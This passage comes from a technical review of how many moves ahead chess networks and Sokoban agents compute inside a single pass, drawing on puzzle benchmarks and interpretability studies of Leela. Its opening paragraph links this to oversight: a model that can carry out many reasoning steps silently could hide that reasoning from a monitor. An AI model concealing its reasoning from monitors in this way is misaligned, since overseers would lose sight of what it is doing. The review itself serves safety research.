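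Monitoring also depends more on what a model can carry out than on what it can discover by itself. A model that learned a five-step method and can apply it over eight steps can hide eight steps of reasoning from a monitor. Developers might extend that range by accident if they reward a model for shorter and shorter reasoning, since this resembles the procedure that took the small transformer from three silent steps to six.

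## Chess puzzles given to networks that do not search

Without a search program, some chess networks solve most of the puzzles that testers give them, including some that an engine solves only at high search depths. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues described a strong network of this kind in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They collected 10 million human games from Lichess and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. They then trained transformers to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, the network rates each legal move in a separate pass and plays the one with the highest rating.

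The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where solving meant finding every move of the recorded solution. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, solved 95.6% with tree search and 56.1% with its policy network alone.

Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appear in the training set. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't explain the scores, and that the network has learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. This doesn't show how far ahead the network looks, because with a good enough evaluation, any puzzle can be solved by looking one move ahead. They say their network solves whole puzzles by relying entirely on good value estimates.

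They also compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers, since extra layers might allow more steps of lookahead. The 2-layer network solved 54.7% of 1,000 puzzles, the 4-layer network 40.5%, the 8-layer network 79.5%, the 16-layer network 81.3% and the 32-layer network 79.5%. These scores combine puzzles of all lengths, so they don't show whether the extra layers helped more with long puzzles.

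Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced mate in their training data as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five had the same label. In one game, their smallest main model had a knight check that forced mate in three but played a different knight check that forced mate in five. That move would fail a mate-in-three puzzle, although it also forces a win.

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a Leela-style network on 500 million games of self-play. Its policy output, which needs only one pass per move, solved 93.5% of the same puzzles under the same whole-solution scoring. When the network instead evaluated the position after each legal move, it solved 97.6%, so one ply of real lookahead removed more than half of the failures. The network's horizon may have been one ply too short, or the network may simply be better at evaluating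 positions than at ranking moves.

### Leela on mates in one to five

The clearest mate-in-n curve comes from BT4, the 15-layer Leela policy network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports its accuracies without search, which are shown in the third row of the table. The last row is a calculation explained below.

| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
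| Positions | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Accuracy (%) | 99.6 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 77.6 | 70.7 |
| First-move accuracy if the test scored whole lines (%) | 99.6 | 97.4 | 91.8 | 87.2 | 91.1 |

The paper's description of the test doesn't specify whether BT4 had to find only the first move or the whole line. It refers to sampling "positions", which suggests that only the first move was required, but Ruoss et al. and Monroe and Chalmers scored whole lines.

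How first-move accuracy changes with mate length depends on whether the test scored first moves or whole lines. If it scored first moves, accuracy falls steadily to 70.7%. Suppose instead that it scored whole lines, and that a mate in three, once the first move has been played, is as hard as an ordinary mate in two. BT4 would then find the first move of a mate in three 0.890/0.970 = 91.8% of the time. The same calculation for the other lengths gives the last row, where accuracy stays at about 90% from mate in three onwards.

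(The paper also gives 93.2% for all the puzzles together. The average over these 85,000 positions is 89.6%, so that figure must come from a different mix or contain an error.)

On either reading, BT4 solves most mates in five, which take nine plies. If it has no shortcut, its horizon is at least nine plies in many of these positions. The curve doesn't set an upper bound on the horizon, because accuracy never comes close to chance. If each further move cut accuracy by 9%, as the step from four to five did, BT4 would still solve half of all mates in eight. This would be hard to test, because Lichess puzzles are already scarce at mate in five.

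BT4 also fails in some positions where depth can't be the reason. In one of the paper's examples, White can mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They trace the error to an overestimate of how much White needed to defend. Such errors could also occur in longer mates, where a tester might easily mistake them for a limit on lookahead.

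### Accuracy by engine depth

Razlighi and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown by depth. They tested an image model and a video model on their 10,000 Lichess puzzles. The image model draws only the next move. The video model draws a sequence of up to eight plies, but the results by depth count only its first move.

Both models start from random noise and normally remove it over 20 or 30 steps. Reading the strongest marks after a single step instead raised first-move accuracy from 56.0% to 62.5% for the image model and from 56.4% to 63.9% for the video model. Any lookahead behind these one-step scores has to happen in a single pass. In a test of earlier versions, accuracy fell with more steps regardless of solution length, whereas more steps should help, especially on long puzzles, if the models used them to search.

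The next table gives one-step accuracy, in per cent, by the shallowest Stockfish depth that finds the answer.

| Engine depth | Video model | Image model | One-ply rule | Most common move in the 16 nearest training positions | Random legal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2 | 67.8 | 42.3 | 29.2 | 5.6 |
| 2–3 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 23.4 | 19.4 | 4.9 |
| 4–5 | 44.1 | 41.5 | 23.6 | 20.3 | 4.8 |
| 6–9 | 41.0 | 37.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 4.8 |
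| 10–30 | 44.8 | 39.3 | 24.1 | 15.9 | 5.1 |

The video model's accuracy drops by more than 20 points after depth 1 and then hardly changes. The one-ply rule (a mate, a capture or a check) follows a similar pattern. With the rule's accuracy as the baseline, the video model's skill score is 0.47 at depth 1, 0.31 at depths 2 to 3, and 0.27 in each of the three deeper groups.

The deepest group has only 145 puzzles, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. An error that large could still hide a moderate decline.

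Razlighi and colleagues attribute much of the drop to general difficulty. Among puzzles with similar human ratings, the video model does only 2.4 points worse on those that need depth 6 or more than on the rest. For the image model, the gap is 8.3 points. But deep puzzles may have high ratings because people find it hard to look that far ahead, so comparing them with shallow puzzles of similar rating could hide some of the effect of depth.

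### Mates, whole puzzles and Connect Four

The same models show a clearer decline when the puzzles are grouped by length of mate. These are again first-move accuracies after one step.

| Puzzle ends in | Puzzles | Video model (%) | Image model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 853 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Mate in 2 | 944 | 87.2 | 85.3 |
| Mate in 3 | 313 | 76.7 | 69.6 |
| Mate in 4 or more | 90 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
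| No mate | 7,800 | 57.5 | 56.4 |

Both models find the first move more often when the solution is a mate in four or more moves than when the puzzle has no mate. Most of the puzzles without a mate have shorter solutions, so the number of moves can't be the main source of their difficulty. Attacks on a king may be easier to recognise than ways of winning material.

Whole-puzzle scores fall much faster than first-move scores as puzzles get longer. The video model solved 92.2% of puzzles in which the solver makes one move, 49.4% with two moves, 25.8% with three, and 12.3% with four or more. Between the last two groups, the whole-puzzle score fell by more than half, while first-move accuracy barely changed, from 57.4% to 57.1%.

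Errors on later moves account for most of that fall. The researchers put the correct position on the board before each later move, even if the model had already made a mistake, and the video model found 66.0% of these moves. At that rate, it would solve about 0.574 × 0.66 × 0.66 = 25% of three-move puzzles, close to the actual figure. The same calculation gives 16% for four moves and 11% for five.

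Razlighi and colleagues also compared video models trained on the first move alone with models trained on the whole line. With one million puzzles, training on the whole line raised first-move accuracy from 33.7% to 41.7%. The gain was 14.7 points on one-move puzzles but only 6.3 points on puzzles with four or more moves, even though later moves matter most in long solutions. What the model learned from the later moves therefore also helped on puzzles that did not need a longer horizon.

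In Connect Four, an exact solver can measure the distance to a win. The researchers trained a separate image model on this game and tested it on 1,000 positions with no immediate win or threat. The player to move had a forced win in 936 of them. After one step of denoising, the model kept the win in 81.5% of positions where winning took up to three of the player's own moves, 84.9% where it took four to seven, 79.5% where it took eight to eleven, and 72.5% where it took twelve or more.

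For comparison, they used a rule that wins at once if possible, blocks an immediate win if not, and otherwise plays the most central column available. The model beat this rule by 14 to 21 points in every group.

A model can choose a correct move when the win is twelve moves away without looking ahead the full 23 plies. The score counts any column that preserves the win, and there may be several. A player can also avoid a bad column by noticing a problem a few plies away, without seeing the win. The small decline from 81.5% to 72.5% might therefore reflect how many columns preserve the win, or how soon problems appear in the others, as much as the distance to the win.

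### What the controls exclude

Razlighi and colleagues ran several controls to see whether simpler methods could explain the chess scores. The next table compares first-move accuracy, in per cent, on all puzzles and on three harder subsets. "Far from training" means that the puzzle position differs from the nearest training position on 13 to 16 squares.

| | All | Sacrifices | Far from training | Engine depth 6+ |
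|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video model, one step | 63.9 | 55.6 | 59.1 | 42.2 |
| Image model, one step | 62.5 | 51.7 | 56.6 | 38.3 |
| One-ply rule | 38.0 | 26.8 | 33.6 | 20.6 |
| Most common move in the 16 nearest | 27.0 | 27.0 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| Random legal move | 5.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

The video model beats the one-ply rule by at least 21 points in every column, so it must do more than pick the most forcing move. But it could do this by evaluating the position one ply ahead much better than the rule does. Stockfish at depth 1, which uses a trained evaluation and a short search through captures, finds 77.5% of the answers. This is more than either model finds, so their overall scores don't require more lookahead than that.

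The last column is better evidence, because Stockfish gets none of these puzzles right at depths 1 to 5. A network that had only copied Stockfish's evaluation and searched no deeper than that would score zero. But labelling puzzles this way picks out positions in which Stockfish's evaluation is misleading. An evaluation with different weaknesses would get some of them right without any deeper search. The video model's score of 42.2% therefore doesn't prove that it looks as far ahead as the labels suggest.

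The researchers split the puzzles by game, so that positions from one game couldn't appear in both training and test sets. They also removed training puzzles that started from a test position. Only 17 of the 10,000 test positions still occurred in the training lines. When the training set grew from one million to three million puzzles, the accuracy of copying from the nearest training position rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, while the image model's accuracy with full denoising rose from 39.9% to 56.0%. These results rule out recall of whole boards as the main explanation for the model's accuracy, but not recall of smaller patterns.

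On 2,000 puzzles, the researchers swapped the colours and turned the board round to match, which changed the models' accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Mirroring the board from left to right lowered their accuracy by up to 4.0 points. The models therefore don't depend much on a pattern's exact colour or location. But this control does little to separate recall from calculation, because the accuracy of copying from the nearest training position also changed by only 1.2 points when the colours were swapped. A large training set presumably contains similar positions for both sides.

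The researchers removed one piece or moved it to a neighbouring square, leaving the squares of the original answer alone, and used Stockfish at depth 18 to check whether the best move had changed. On boards where it had, the image model found the new best move 39.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for copying and 5.1% for a random legal move. In one example, the model sacrificed a rook to force mate in three. When the researchers added a white bishop that guarded h8, the model instead moved the queen to h8, which gave mate immediately.

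This rules out a response that ignores the changed piece. But it doesn't measure how far ahead a network looks, because nobody graded the new positions by depth. In the bishop example the new answer is a mate in one, so a network could find it by looking one ply ahead. The video model, read after one step, also kept its old move on 37.0% of the boards where another move had become best.

Lichess applies the sacrifice tag to a whole solution, so the first move of a tagged puzzle might not give anything up. The researchers calculated the result of the exchanges on the target square and found 699 puzzles in which the first move itself loses material, so a player who only maximises material on the next move would reject it. The video model found 52.6% of these moves and the image model 48.2%, while neither the rule nor copying got above 26.6%.

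A network might still recognise a typical sacrifice without following it to the end. Experienced players know many attacks in which a piece is worth giving up near an exposed king, and the three million puzzles used for training include many examples. On 139 sacrifice puzzles that need engine depth 6 or more, the video model scored 42.4% and no baseline exceeded 22.3%. This result doesn't exclude recognition either, because a familiar attack can take many plies to finish.

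### KinGPT and the case for pattern-matching

Tang interprets similar scores as evidence of pattern-matching. On puzzles with mate in one to three moves, the best version of KinGPT, the 25-million-parameter model, found 84.6% of the moves and solved 74.5% of the puzzles in full. The base version of ChessGPT, with 3 billion parameters, found 27.9% and solved 16.1%.

Tang also compared KinGPT with C1-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters that writes a short analysis before choosing a move. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), led by a different Tang, introduced C1-4B in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*. They argue that a model must anticipate replies and evaluate the results to find the right first move, and that this lookahead separates calculation from superficial pattern-matching. They therefore take first-move accuracy as a sign of how well a model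 reasons.

KinGPT produces no written analysis, yet it found 70.3% of first moves across 20 kinds of puzzle, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B. KinGPT scored 84.7% on mates in one and 82.8% on mates in two, while C1-4B scored 61.1% and 54.7%.

The two models solved different samples of each kind of puzzle, and their training also differed. KinGPT trained on 13.4 million positions labeled with their best moves, while C1-4B trained on about 40,000 puzzles in each of its two stages. The comparison still shows that a model can reach a high first-move score without writing out any lookahead, though KinGPT could be looking ahead within a single forward pass.

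Tang's argument relies heavily on KinGPT being a small model with no ability outside chess puzzles. But a narrow system can still search. Stockfish, for example, only plays chess, and it looks many plies ahead. The controls that Razlighi and colleagues used, such as copying from similar positions or changing one piece, would provide stronger evidence for pattern-matching, but Tang doesn't report them for KinGPT.

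KinGPT and the one-step video model happen to have the same first-move accuracy on sacrifice puzzles, 55.6%, although on different samples. Tang attributes such scores to patterns, while Razlighi and colleagues describe lookahead that a model acquires in training. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Both Ruoss and colleagues and Monroe and Chalmers trained their networks on ordinary games rather than puzzle collections, so the networks can't have learned what a typical puzzle answer looks like. They must have learned something that also works in ordinary games, whether that is lookahead or a very good evaluation.

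### How the choice of puzzles shapes the curve

Lichess puzzles come from real games, often just after a player has made a mistake, and an engine has checked that each has a single correct first move. Razlighi and colleagues found an equally good alternative in only 0.2% of starting positions. Requiring a single answer makes scoring easy but favours positions with a forcing continuation, in which a check or capture leaves the opponent little choice. This is why the one-ply rule finds 38.0% of the answers, including 24.1% of those that need engine depth 10 or more.

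Forcing lines can flatten a depth curve, because a longer mate adds few lines to consider when the moves are forcing. Long mates from human games are probably forcing more often than long mates in general, because the players had to reach the position and the puzzle needs a clear answer.

A network that trains on such puzzles can also learn that an unusual move is likely to be right. If a queen sacrifice works in most of the training positions that allow one, playing it is a good guess. In an ordinary game, most queen sacrifices lose the queen for nothing. A fairer test would include similar positions where the sacrifice fails, and the single-piece changes only partly do this.

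Long puzzles are also rare. The counts in Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* come to about 6.35 million puzzles:

| Moves by the solver | Puzzles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 959,551 | 15% |
| 2 | 3,250,095 | 51% |
| 3 | 1,628,768 | 26% |
| 4 or more | 512,254 | 8% |

About 1.97 million of the puzzles end in mate. The test set of Razlighi and colleagues contains only 90 mates in four or more moves, so the image model's 64.4% score on them has a margin of error of about ten points. Its apparent decline from 69.6% at mate in three could therefore be due to chance. BT4's score for mates in five has a margin of error of only about one point, but its curve does not extend to longer mates.

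A network also has fewer examples to learn from when a kind of puzzle is rare. If it solves a smaller share of long mates, it may have been able to learn them but seen too few in training. Razlighi and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising steadily at three million training puzzles. Accuracy also depends on architecture. They trained a classifier with an output designed to score chess moves on one million of the same puzzles, and it found 78.5% of first moves after eight passes through the data. The accuracy of their other models on deep puzzles is therefore not an upper limit on what a network can learn.

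### No single horizon

The video model's horizon depends almost entirely on how the tester calculates it. With a 50% threshold for correct first moves, the horizon is 1 if the tester sorts puzzles by engine depth, but at least seven plies if by length of mate. If the 50% threshold applies to whole puzzles instead, the model passes only when the solver has a single move to make. If it only has to beat the one-ply rule, it passes in every group, including the one at engine depths 10 to 30.

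None of these results shows a depth at which the model stops looking ahead. If a network always searched exactly five plies, recognised checkmate, and otherwise had no useful evaluation, it would solve every mate in three and do no better than guessing on mates in four. Instead, BT4's accuracy falls from 89.0% on mates in three to 77.6% on mates in four, and the video model's accuracy barely changes with engine depth after the initial drop.

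A gently falling curve could come from a network that searches but makes more mistakes in longer lines, or from one that only recognises patterns, as in the earlier comparison of two such networks. It could also come from a network that looks further ahead in some positions than in others, perhaps when replies are forced.

A nearly flat curve is even less informative, because the label may have little to do with what makes a puzzle hard for the network. Engine depth is the search depth at which Stockfish overcomes the weaknesses of its own evaluation. A depth-20 puzzle might be no harder than a depth-4 puzzle for a network with different weaknesses, whether the network looks two plies ahead or ten.

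Chess results can therefore support a lower bound on how far ahead a network looks only if the network has no adequate shortcut, and the controls rule out only the simpler shortcuts. For BT4, that bound would be nine plies, based on the mates in five it solves. The curves give no upper bound, because no network that plays mostly legal moves falls to chance at any tested depth. Longer puzzles from the same database would help only a little, because its long mates are few and probably unusually forcing. A more useful set would keep the number of legal replies fixed as the mates get longer, and pair each mate with a similar position in which the final move fails.

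## Chess scores compared with what the network computes inside

Examining a network's internal computation tests how far ahead it looks more directly than puzzle scores do. If the network follows a line of play, it should store some record of the later moves, and disturbing that record should change its first move. In a Leela policy network older than BT4, researchers have found clear effects of this kind at the third ply, uneven ones at the fifth and faint ones at the seventh.

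### Three ways to look for a future move

At every layer, Leela has separate activations, the numbers that hold its intermediate results, for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela would store information about a future move on the square where the piece lands. In the knight sacrifice described at the start, those squares are g6, where the knight lands on the first ply, and h4, where the rook gives mate on the third.

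One method is to replace some of the network's activations. The researchers change the board slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the right move no longer works, and run the network on both boards. They then rerun the original board, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability of the right move drops, the network's choice depended on information in the activations they replaced.

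Each layer has 24 attention heads, each with a 64 × 64 grid of attention weights between squares. To test how the information travels, the researchers set one weight to zero, such as the one that carries information from h4 to g6, and again measure the effect on the right move.

The third method trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict a later move's destination square from Leela's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

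### The third ply

For Jenner and colleagues to keep a puzzle, Leela had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%. A network with only 390,000 parameters, against Leela's 109 million, had to give each of them 10% or less. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was forcing. About 22,500 puzzles passed. (Two later papers that reuse the procedure give stricter thresholds, 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply.)

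The small network also helped select the altered boards. Each change had to cut Leela's probability for the right move below 10% while hardly affecting the small network, so that the test would detect things only Leela computes.

In the knight sacrifice, the altered square, h6, matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. Averaged over all the puzzles, replacing the third ply's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first ply's landing square, replacing the most sensitive other square lowered the log odds by 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

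One attention head, the twelfth in layer 12, often carries information from the third ply's landing square back to the first ply's landing square. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 (equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%) in more than 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the movement of a particular piece. When the researchers stopped these heads from carrying information out of the third ply's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use information about what the piece would do after reaching that square.

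The probe correctly predicted the square where the piece lands on the third ply 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights.

These results are strong evidence that the third ply affects Leela's choice in the selected puzzles. They are weaker evidence against pattern recognition, because the filter removes only patterns that a network with 390,000 parameters can learn. A much larger network might have learned a mating pattern that includes h4, in which case the activations on h4 would also matter.

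The results also depend heavily on sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of puzzles before selection. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%.

Jenner and colleagues chose to study the network's lookahead at three plies and didn't test for a limit. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly calls such studies "horizon-bound".

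### The fifth and seventh plies

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to later plies in the same network. The size of the effect depended on which moves land on the same square. At the fifth ply, replacing activations had:

- a strong effect when the opponent has just captured the piece that moved on the third ply, and the solver then plays elsewhere
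- a moderate effect when the third, fourth and fifth plies all land on different squares
- a weak effect when the solver's fifth ply captures the piece that the opponent has just moved.

The third ply shows the same order. The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth ply and, in a few types of puzzle, from the seventh. Cruz suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms at different distances. This head matters more in puzzles that end in mate, and a different head in layer 12 matters more in the rest, so a horizon measured on mate puzzles may not apply to other positions.

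At the seventh ply, replacing activations had only a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is probably near the limit of Leela's lookahead.

The choice of puzzles might explain part of this decline. Seven-ply puzzles are scarce, so Cruz relaxed the filter to get 2,200 of them. The relaxed filter allowed the small network to give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer required the opponent's reply to be obvious. The stated thresholds also require Leela to find only the first three plies. If Leela couldn't find the seventh ply even when it was the next move to play, there would be little reason to expect a trace of it six plies earlier.

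Jenner and colleagues had followed only the best line, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares several lines. Cruz found 609 puzzles without a mate in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Disturbing the third ply of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as would happen if Leela compared the two lines. The samples were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles of each type.

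### Seven plies inside and nine outside

BT4 solves most mates in five, which take nine plies. The internal evidence of looking ahead, which fades at the seventh ply, comes from a different network. Both networks have 15 layers, but BT4 is wider, with 1,024 numbers per square instead of 768, and it plays better. The puzzles also differ, because the seven-ply set isn't limited to mates.

Both figures could be right even for a single network. Suppose a network follows a mate in five for seven plies, reaching a position where the opponent has one reply left before mate. A good learned evaluation could recognise that position as won, so the network would solve the puzzle with a horizon of seven plies. It might instead recognise the whole attack from the first position without following any of the moves.

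A network could also look ahead selectively. Replacing activations on the landing squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect, so forced replies may play little part in the network's choice of move. If the network skips them, it only has to track five of its own moves in a mate in five.

The internal tests may also be too insensitive to detect the later plies, because replacing activations one square at a time can miss information spread over several squares. The opponent's replies show how this might happen. Cruz's probe identified their landing squares accurately, even though replacing the activations there had almost no effect. Researchers would have to run both kinds of test on the same network, with the same mates, to distinguish between these explanations.

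Another possible measure of depth is which layers contribute most to the choice of move. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of any chosen rating. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the contributions toward deeper layers. The shift was larger for a puzzle's correct move than for the best other move, by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. The extra shift therefore didn't grow with the length of the mate. Because these figures measure a change with rating, they don't show how many layers each mate needs.

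### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek give the main counterexample to the upper bound. They used the same Leela network as Jenner and colleagues. To find which move ranked first partway through a pass, they switched off all the later layers and sent the intermediate result straight to the output stage. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

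A filter like that of Jenner and colleagues yielded 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in mate, and about half of those are mates in two. A tester who looked only at the network's final choice of move would count every forgotten puzzle as a failure, and might conclude that the network can't look three plies ahead.

Some of these middle-layer successes could be luck, since a puzzle qualifies if any one layer gets it right. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the network's last feed-forward step. A probe could also identify the landing square of the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

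The strongest evidence comes from switching off attention entries. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which replacing activations had shown signs of lookahead and the right move ranked first at the second-to-last layer. They then counted how often each attention cut moved it out of first place.

| Attention weights set to zero | Right move loses first place (%) |
|---|---|
| Third ply's square to first ply's square, in the layer-12 head | 29.9 |
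| All 4,095 other weights in that head | 9.8 |
| The largest other weight in that head | 5.8 |
| Third ply's square to first ply's square, in that head and one in layer 13 | 44.4 |
| The largest other weight in each of those two heads | 7.5 |

The middle layers therefore needed information about the third ply in many of these puzzles. In the rest, the information may have taken another route, or the network may not have needed it. The increase from 29.9% to 44.4% shows that one head can partly make up for the loss of another, so testing a single head can underestimate lookahead.

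### A preference for safe moves

About 87% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this causes the failures, they added a fixed vector to the layer 13 activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats. They derived the vector's direction from ordinary positions, not puzzles. With this adjustment, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

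This figure probably overstates how many solutions the network had already worked out. Most puzzle answers are aggressive, so pushing the network towards aggressive moves should raise its score even on puzzles that no layer had solved. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles fits the explanation of Sandmann and colleagues, though those puzzles may also have been easier.

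We can also estimate from these figures how common forgetting is. The network originally failed about 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles. With the adjustment, it solved 519 of those but failed 129 that it had solved before. For both recovery rates to hold, about 450 of the original failures, or roughly 40%, must have been forgotten puzzles.

The training objective doesn't explain the override. Leela's policy network learns to copy the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move.

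Leela also has a second output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. One ply of real search would therefore correct most of these errors. But before any move, this output gave an average win probability of only 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the right move, so the final evaluation reflected little of whatever the middle layers had worked out.

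### BT4's missed mate in one

BT4 makes a similar error one ply from mate. In the position described earlier, it gives an immediate queen mate on h7 a probability of only 28.8%. The mate works because White's bishop protects the queen and Black's rook doesn't defend h7. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports signs that the network represents both facts. Strongly suppressing the signals for the bishop's control of h7 cut the probability of the mate to 0.7%, and adding a false signal that the rook defended h7 cut it to 9.3%.

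Suppressing the signal for White's own pawn on g2 instead raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%, almost as much as removing the pawn from the board. BT4 was already using the facts that make the move checkmate, but its estimate of White's defensive needs outweighed them.

Many of BT4's other failures are also near misses. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained the network further through self-play without search. About 2,000 training steps raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%. The right move had been the original network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. The extra training recovered none of the puzzles in which the original network had given the right move a probability below about 5%. This suggests that the training mostly reordered moves that already ranked highly and did little to extend how far ahead the network looks.

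Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version on puzzles alone. It made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in actual play. A preference for safe moves may therefore help in most games even though it lowers puzzle scores.

### How far the internal evidence goes

The internal evidence supports a lower bound of three plies on how far ahead the network looks in selected puzzles, and five in some types of puzzle. The evidence for seven plies is weak. As Cruz says explicitly, none of this evidence settles whether the network follows the moves or recognises a pattern that includes their squares.

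Internal checks are more useful for the upper bound, because they can show that a particular failure has another cause. A tester could apply the network's output stage to the middle layers on every failed puzzle and exclude the puzzles where the right move ranked first in one of those layers. The remaining failures still wouldn't prove that the network looks only a few moves ahead. The output stage was trained only on the last layer, so it might miss a solution that a middle layer holds in a different form.

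If longer mates involve more sacrifices, the preference for safe moves could partly explain BT4's lower accuracy on them. Counting the forgotten puzzles at each mate length would test this.

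## Sokoban levels and extra time to think

The chess networks discussed so far make one pass per move and keep no memory of earlier passes. Researchers have studied Sokoban networks whose memory carries over from one move to the next. They can give such a network more time before it acts and measure how many more levels it solves.

Sokoban suits a test of lookahead because a bad push can lose a level long before the loss becomes visible. Exact solvers can also check whether a position is still solvable, so a tester can find the push that made it unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used A* search to find shortest solutions, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level.

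Their levels come from Boxoban, a large collection of computer-generated levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) made for *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Each level has four boxes and an 8×8 playing area that includes some walls. The unfiltered set comes straight from the generator. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small network, wiped its memory after every move, and kept only the levels it failed ten times. For the hard set, they trained a larger network on unfiltered and medium levels and kept 3,332 medium levels it failed ten times.

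These grades reflect which levels earlier networks failed to solve, not how many steps ahead a solver must look. The medium set is probably also skewed towards levels where memory helps, since the network used to select it had no memory.

Solution length doesn't show how hard a level is to search either. The median unfiltered training level takes 30 moves, and so does a straight corridor of 32 squares with the player at one end, a target at the other and one box in between. The corridor has at most 496 positions of player and box, and no push can make it unsolvable. A room with 40 floor squares and four boxes has about 3.3 million positions, many of them unsolvable. *PACE* grades its levels by the number of boxes, but more boxes bring both more positions and longer solutions on average, so a tester can't tell which of the two caused a failure.

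### Networks with a memory of the board

The main network of Guez and colleagues is DRC(3,3), where DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It stores a set of numbers for every square of the board and updates each square mainly from its neighbours. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. The stored numbers carry over to the next move. The network has no search program or built-in rules of Sokoban. It learns by trial and error, earning points for placing boxes and finishing levels and losing a little for every step.

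The table gives the share of new levels solved, in per cent.

| Network | Unfiltered | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result on each set, Guez and colleagues | 99 | 95 | 80 |
| DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues | 99.3 | 76.6 | – |
| Network without memory, Taufeeque and colleagues | 97.9 | 59.4 | – |

Differences in training probably explain much of the gap on medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues trained only on unfiltered levels. Guez and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) directly on medium levels, and it reached 91.5%.

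One network's failure on the hard set is weak evidence about what this kind of network can do. A DRC(3,3) had failed each of those levels ten times, but a network from the same family, with nine layers that run once per move, solved 80% of them after training on medium levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% but took 10 hours, while the network alone took less than 48 minutes.

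The test levels were new, so memorising levels can't explain these scores. DRC(3,3) trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

### Idle steps before the first move

Researchers give a network extra time by showing it the starting position several times and discarding the moves it chooses. Guez and colleagues tried up to ten of these idle steps, and success on medium levels rose by about five percentage points. A simpler recurrent network, which doesn't keep a separate memory for each square, did not improve.

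Taufeeque and colleagues found that six idle steps raised the network's success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, with a slight decline beyond 16 steps. Six idle steps increase the computation before the first move from nine layers to 63. The network normally fails 23.4% of medium levels, so the extra time eliminates about a fifth of its failures.

The network solved some levels with six idle steps but not without them. On these levels, it put its first box on a target about four moves too early when it had no idle steps, and many of them can't be solved with such greedy moves. In one example, it pushed a box one square to the right, then cut off a third box while moving a second towards a target. With idle steps, it placed the second box first and left room for the others.

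Levels that needed more idle steps also had longer optimal solutions on average. But the number of idle steps was at most weakly related to the number of positions A* had to examine. The network therefore seems to use the extra time differently from a standard search program.

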